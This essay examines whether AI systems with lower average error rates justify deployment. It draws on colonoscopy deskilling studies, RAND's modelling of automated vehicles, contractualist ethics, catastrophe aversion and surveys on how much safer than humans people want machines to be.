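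The examinations with AI also suggest that the patients may have changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4% without AI, even though a randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about 20%. If the device had that effect in Poland, the same doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2). That is close to the 22.4% they found on days without AI, so a change in patients could explain the figures without any loss of skill.

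Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that doctors in the randomised trials may already have been doing worse without AI because they had become used to having it. If so, the trials compared the AI with a human baseline that AI use had lowered, which made the AI look better than it was.

The drop in detection was also uneven, at 15.1 percentage points for the five female endoscopists and 2.9 for the 14 male ones, a difference that could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study does not show that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths.

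*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind of deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested what happens when the AI is taken away. Their Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 millimetres across.

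| Norwegian endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as in Poland. However, the AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

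The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

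All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, so the studies cannot show what happens when people stop doing a task altogether. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, AI reduced the number of scan readings by 44%. If a hospital responded by employing fewer radiologists and later withdrew the software, it could not immediately go back to having two radiologists read every scan.

In the two-year example, suppose that drivers get out of practice during a year of full deployment and would cause 120 deaths a year instead of 100 when they took over again. Expected deaths under reversible full deployment would rise only from 150 to 154. If the drivers would cause 150 deaths a year, full deployment and the 10% pilot would both have 160 expected deaths, because people in the pilot stay in practice by doing nine-tenths of the driving. If driving skills declined any further under full deployment,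 the pilot would be safer.

An operator can check for such a loss by having people do some of the work without the machine and measuring their results. Regular days without AI would show whether doctors' own detection rates were falling. But if the Polish result is right, those days would not be enough to prevent the decline.

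## Does a lower average error rate justify deployment?

A lower average error rate is a strong reason to deploy a system, because fewer people get hurt. The main objections concern who gets hurt, how the system behaves, and whether much of the harm could come at once. These objections are strongest when the system is only slightly safer than people, or when nobody can be sure how safe it is.

### The cost of waiting

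Crashes killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. If automated cars would kill fewer people per mile, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many more. They compared allowing automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves ran the comparison in 500 imagined futures. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the early policy saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. Two of the futures show how:

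| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first self-driving cars would save few lives directly. If they were 10% safer than human drivers and did 5% of the driving, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would prevent about 26,600. Introducing self-driving cars early therefore saves lives mainly by making safer cars widespread sooner.

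How far a lower average error rate justifies deployment depends on assumptions about learning and adoption. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they drive more. In their scenario where cars are sold early, the cars are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the strict policy would allow sales. If developers could reach the same standard by 2035 using simulation and small test fleets, the strict policy would delay sales by 15 years instead of 20. The adoption assumption favors the strict policy, because buyers take up nearly perfect cars faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40.

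In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves explain that the user supplies these assumptions and others about growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. The 500 futures therefore show that the conclusion holds under many different assumptions, but they are not 500 pieces of evidence for it. In the futures most favourable to waiting, the policies led to similar numbers of deaths.

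Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, an automated vehicle company, after working on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

Kalra did not recommend the 10% threshold. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the two futures above, early introduction would save more lives on average unless it had more than a 47% chance of causing a backlash that wiped out its entire benefit (1 − 580,000 ÷ 1,100,000), assuming that late introduction carried no such risk. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each was enough to shut down the programmes of Uber and Cruise. But Waymo kept expanding after both, so neither backlash stopped the industry.

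Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes exceeds RAND's 75% threshold. However, RAND's model counts deaths, and Waymo's record on deaths is inconclusive. The debate over deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers now matters more for freeways and for companies that have not published enough data to show how safe they are.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the highway safety offices of American states, used Waymo's results to argue against waiting for driverless cars to be perfect. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, says people should judge these cars by consistent data over millions of miles rather than overreact to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident.

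A single crash hardly changes an average crash rate, but we can learn more from it about a machine than about a person, because other copies of the machine probably share whatever fault caused it.

### Germany's positive risk balance

In its 2017 report, the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that authorities should license an automated system only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving (a positive risk balance). If a system met that condition, the commission did not regard technically unavoidable risks as a reason to keep it off the road.

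The commission did not treat a reduction in total harm as a justification for harming particular people. It prohibited weighing victims against one another in an unavoidable crash, or choosing between them by age, sex or other personal features. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

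In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that regulators and companies rely too heavily on net risk. Koopman and Widen keep a positive risk balance as one requirement, but they also want companies to limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards, satisfy regulators about particular risks as well as the total, and address ethical and equity concerns.

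Koopman and Widen add that a like-for-like human baseline is hard to find. The commission's word "promises" also allows a regulator to approve a system based on the developer's simulations and tests, without waiting for proof of its effect on deaths.

### People who would have been safe with a human driver

Even when total harm falls, a machine may injure people whom a human driver would not have injured. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. On a maximising view, such as utilitarianism, the right policy is the one with the best total outcome. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and machines would kill 40, then on this view the city should use the machines, even if all 40 would have been safe with human drivers.

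Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rejects this way of adding up harms and benefits across people. It holds that a policy is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and small complaints from many people do not combine to outweigh one person's very serious complaint.

The verdict on driverless cars then depends on when people make their objections. An ex post contractualist considers how the policy will turn out for different people, including those who will die. A person whom a driverless car will kill has the strongest possible complaint against driverless cars, but a person whom a human driver will kill has an equally strong complaint against human drivers. Contractualists disagree about whether to break this tie by comparing how many people would die under each policy. Benefits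 other than safety count for much less, because one person's cheaper taxi ride is not as important as another person's life. Applied strictly, this test would rule out much ordinary traffic.

An ex ante contractualist considers each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015) defends this approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. Suppose the city has a million people equally exposed to traffic, and machines would reduce each person's annual risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Everyone's prospects improve, including those of the 40 people who will die, so nobody has a reasonable objection. The number of deaths still matters because it determines each person's risk, but nobody has to add up different people's complaints.

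Barbara Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that any workable approach to risk has to trade some people's interests against other people's, which contractualists set out to avoid. Her criticism is most persuasive when everyone faces the same risk, because comparing one person's prospects then gives the same answer as comparing totals.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions when risks are unequal. Suppose a city has a million car occupants, each with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and 10,000 cyclists, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk. A developer has time for only one update and must choose between halving deaths among car occupants and preventing all deaths among cyclists.

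| | Lives saved per year | Reduction in each person's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Update for car occupants | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Update for cyclists | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

A maximiser would choose the first update. An ex ante contractualist would probably choose the second, even though 40 more people would die, because each cyclist gains 20 times as much as each car occupant. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the same conflict in public health, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits many people's intuitions about such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of those intuitions.

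Ex ante contractualism also has trouble explaining why a company would owe anything to a pedestrian whom its car injures. Most people think that it does, even if deploying the car was the right decision. But if the pedestrian had no complaint when the company deployed the car, it is unclear why the company would owe them something after the crash. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concludes that the theory cannot explain this.

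Automated cars can harm people whom human drivers would not have harmed. This is a reason to compensate those people, but not a strong reason to keep human drivers if everyone's risk falls. It is hard to check whether everyone's risk falls, because a lower average can hide a higher risk for some group, such as wheelchair users whom the software often fails to recognise.

### When somebody's risk goes up

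If machines make cycling more dangerous while making car travel safer, cyclists can object before anyone is hurt, because they would face more risk so that other people can face less. Some contractualists would permit a socially useful but risky activity only if nobody could expect to be worse off because of it.

There is little evidence that robotaxis have shifted risk in this way. Koopman (2024) points out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents (15%) on a San Francisco Fire Department list happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district with high drug use. Without mileage and a human baseline for the district, this does not show that robotaxis are unusually dangerous there. Teoh and colleagues mention a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, but one such crash cannot show whether children are at greater risk than before. Even if a fleet had injured 10 children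 where human drivers would also have injured 10, its true rate could be anything from about half to 1.8 times the human rate.

When a technology reduces harm overall but raises the risk to one group, that does not always justify giving up the overall benefit. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars killed some children in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived, while saving many more people. Regulators allowed less forceful airbags and warned parents to put children in the back seat, so most people kept the protection. A robotaxi operator can slow its cars near schools or keep them off certain streets until it has fixed a problem. A group whose risk has risen has a much stronger objection if the operator could easily have reduced that risk and did not.

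### Negligent driving with a good average

A driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot escape liability by pointing to thirty years without a crash. Koopman thinks the same should be true of a machine. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he describes negligent driving as decisions that people would consider reckless or unreasonable if a human driver made them. He wants companies to keep such behaviour acceptably rare, as well as keeping net risk low.

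In the interview *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each dramatic crash, people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. He gives the example of Cruise, which stopped operating despite claiming a large safety advantage over human drivers. He may be right about how the public will react, but this does not show that the public would be justified in rejecting a system that hurts fewer people.

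A better reason to take negligence seriously is that it can expose a fault shared by the whole fleet before that fault kills anyone. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* counts blocking a fire engine, passing a stopped school bus and driving against the traffic as safety incidents even when nobody is hurt. Crash rates omit most of these incidents.

Human drivers are often negligent too. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, so did five other vehicles. Koopman asks for a low rate of negligence, not perfection. A fair test would therefore compare how often people and machines drive negligently in the same places, but hardly anyone has those figures.

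A regulator can also hold a company responsible for negligent driving without banning its whole fleet. Suppose a fleet causes a quarter as many injuries as human drivers would, but occasionally makes an inexcusable mistake. The company could compensate the victim as if a negligent person had been driving, and keep its cars out of the conditions that led to the mistake until it had fixed the fault. Banning the whole fleet would punish the company more, but more people would be injured. The case for a wider ban is stronger if the fault could appear anywhere, or if the company has already claimed to have fixed it.

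### One disaster or many scattered deaths

Suppose one machine causes 50 separate deaths every year. Another has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster that kills 5,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both cause 50 deaths a year on average. Someone who prefers the first is catastrophe averse.

One way to represent such a preference is to give an accident that kills N people a weight of N^α. If α is 1, every death counts equally, however many people die together. If α is above 1, large accidents count for more than their share:

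| α | Weighted harm per year, scattered deaths | Weighted harm per year, rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 50 | 13 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 50 | 275 |

Safety regulators express a similar idea with F–N curves. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator then draws a line on the same graph and treats any risk above it as intolerable. British regulators have used a limit of one accident in 5,000 years for accidents that kill 50 or more people around a hazardous industrial site. Suppose a regulator draws a line through that point, using the formula:

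highest tolerable frequency = constant ÷ N^γ

| Deaths, at least | Limit if γ = 1 | Limit if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years |

An accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare if γ is 1 and a hundred times as rare if γ is 2, so the line with γ at 2 is catastrophe averse. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on major industrial hazards, requires judgements about safety measures to take account of many people being killed "in one go", but does not depend on a particular line.

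Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is certain to live. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk is fairer and leaves the average at one death, but it creates a 25% chance that both will die.

This conflict arises because Keeney assumed that the risks were independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, argue that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the analysis to correlated risks. Their point is easy to see with two people and a coin:

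| Arrangement | First person's risk | Second person's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second person is certain to die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each faces an independent risk | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One coin toss decides whether both die | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every row has an average of one death. The last three rows are equally fair beforehand, but they differ greatly in the chance that both people die. A fleet with a shared fault resembles the last row. If its operator releases updates in stages, or runs different software in different cars, its failures become more like those in the second row. Nobody's risk has to rise if the alternative software is as good. So an operator can often make a disaster less likely without making the risk less evenly shared.

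It is less clear that society should accept more deaths on average to avoid a disaster. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 showed people accepting catastrophic risks over more evenly spread ones, three showed the opposite and three were mixed. For example, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were.

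One exception, Hammerton and colleagues' *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), tested a choice like Keeney's, between the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group and an equal, independent risk for everyone. In the version that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 100 of 118 people preferred the certain loss of one person in a group of 100 to independent risks with a 26% chance of two or more deaths. But in a later study, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

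These answers may not be a reliable guide to policy, because the choices were hypothetical and wording had a large effect. In one well-known problem about a disease, most people chose the safe option when the question mentioned lives saved and the gamble when it mentioned deaths, although the outcomes were identical. The type of risk may matter too. A study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, while one of road accidents found the opposite, with an estimated exponent α of 0.84.

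There is also a moral argument against catastrophe aversion. Dying at the same time as others does not make a death worse for the person who dies. If a regulator spends money on preventing a rare disaster when the same money would prevent more deaths in ordinary crashes, more people will die on average. Dying together can even spare some suffering. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four must fly and one of four planes is defective, they should all take the same plane. Each person's risk of dying stays the same, but they are much less likely to be left mourning one another.

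Much of the case for fearing disasters still holds despite this argument, because disasters do harm beyond the immediate deaths. If 2,000 people are injured in an hour, some will die because there are not enough ambulances. An analyst can count those deaths without giving any death extra weight. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic et al., 1984) goes further, arguing that no formula based on the number of deaths is adequate, partly because an accident can signal future trouble. A crash that kills one person but reveals a fault in 4,000 cars may deserve more attention than a deadlier crash with an ordinary cause.

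A fleet's risk of disaster can also grow while its crash rate stays the same. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but requests for help from the other cars overwhelmed its staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, call for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Such a rule would target shared failures directly, which a stricter limit on the average crash rate would not.

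### How safe do people want machines to be?

Surveys suggest that most people want machines to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some people judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for as many people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of the present level.

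*How safe is safe enough?*, by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), reports three experiments with 4,566 people. Shariff and colleagues attribute the high safety demands for self-driving cars to people's distrust of algorithms and to most people's belief that they drive better than average. Both biases proved hard to overcome, and the researchers warn that these biases could delay the adoption of cars that would save lives.

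Some people who think they are better than average are right, though. Suppose nine drivers each have 1 crash per million miles and a tenth has 11. Their average is 2, so nine of the ten are better than average. A machine that was 10% safer than the average would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, 80% more than each of those nine. Replacing all ten drivers with the machine would still reduce total crashes, but nine of them would have a reason to keep driving. Surveys of what people would buy or ride in are therefore a poor guide to what regulators should permit. They also leave out pedestrians, who cannot choose which cars drive past them.

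Uncertainty is another good reason to ask for a margin. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman concedes that it would be hard to justify holding back robotaxis already 100 times safer than human drivers until they were 1,000 times safer. But if they are only about as safe as human drivers, and that estimate is quite uncertain, he thinks "close enough" may not be good enough, especially if some vulnerable groups face a higher risk.

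Shared faults can make it reasonable to require a large safety margin. In the earlier example, a fleet with a hidden fault was no safer than people in the long run, but would have appeared four times as safe in 58% of years. It would therefore not be irrational to reject a fleet that looked only twice as safe. The example does not prove that four is the right number, since a different fault would give a different one. It also does not show that the people in the surveys were thinking about shared faults. They were judging stated levels of risk, so uncertainty should have affected their answers only if they doubted the figures. Rheinberger and Treich note that people in similar experiments may do so.

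The required safety margin should therefore shrink as evidence accumulates. A company with a short record and no published mileage should have to show a larger advantage than one with years of independent data, or accept a smaller fleet in the meantime. But uncertainty cannot justify requiring a hundredfold improvement from a system already known to be much safer than people. If human drivers kill 100 people a year and a machine would kill 20, waiting a year for a version that would kill only 1 would lead to 80 more deaths during the wait and prevent 19 a year afterward. Making up for the delay would take more than four years, even if the first version never improved in use.
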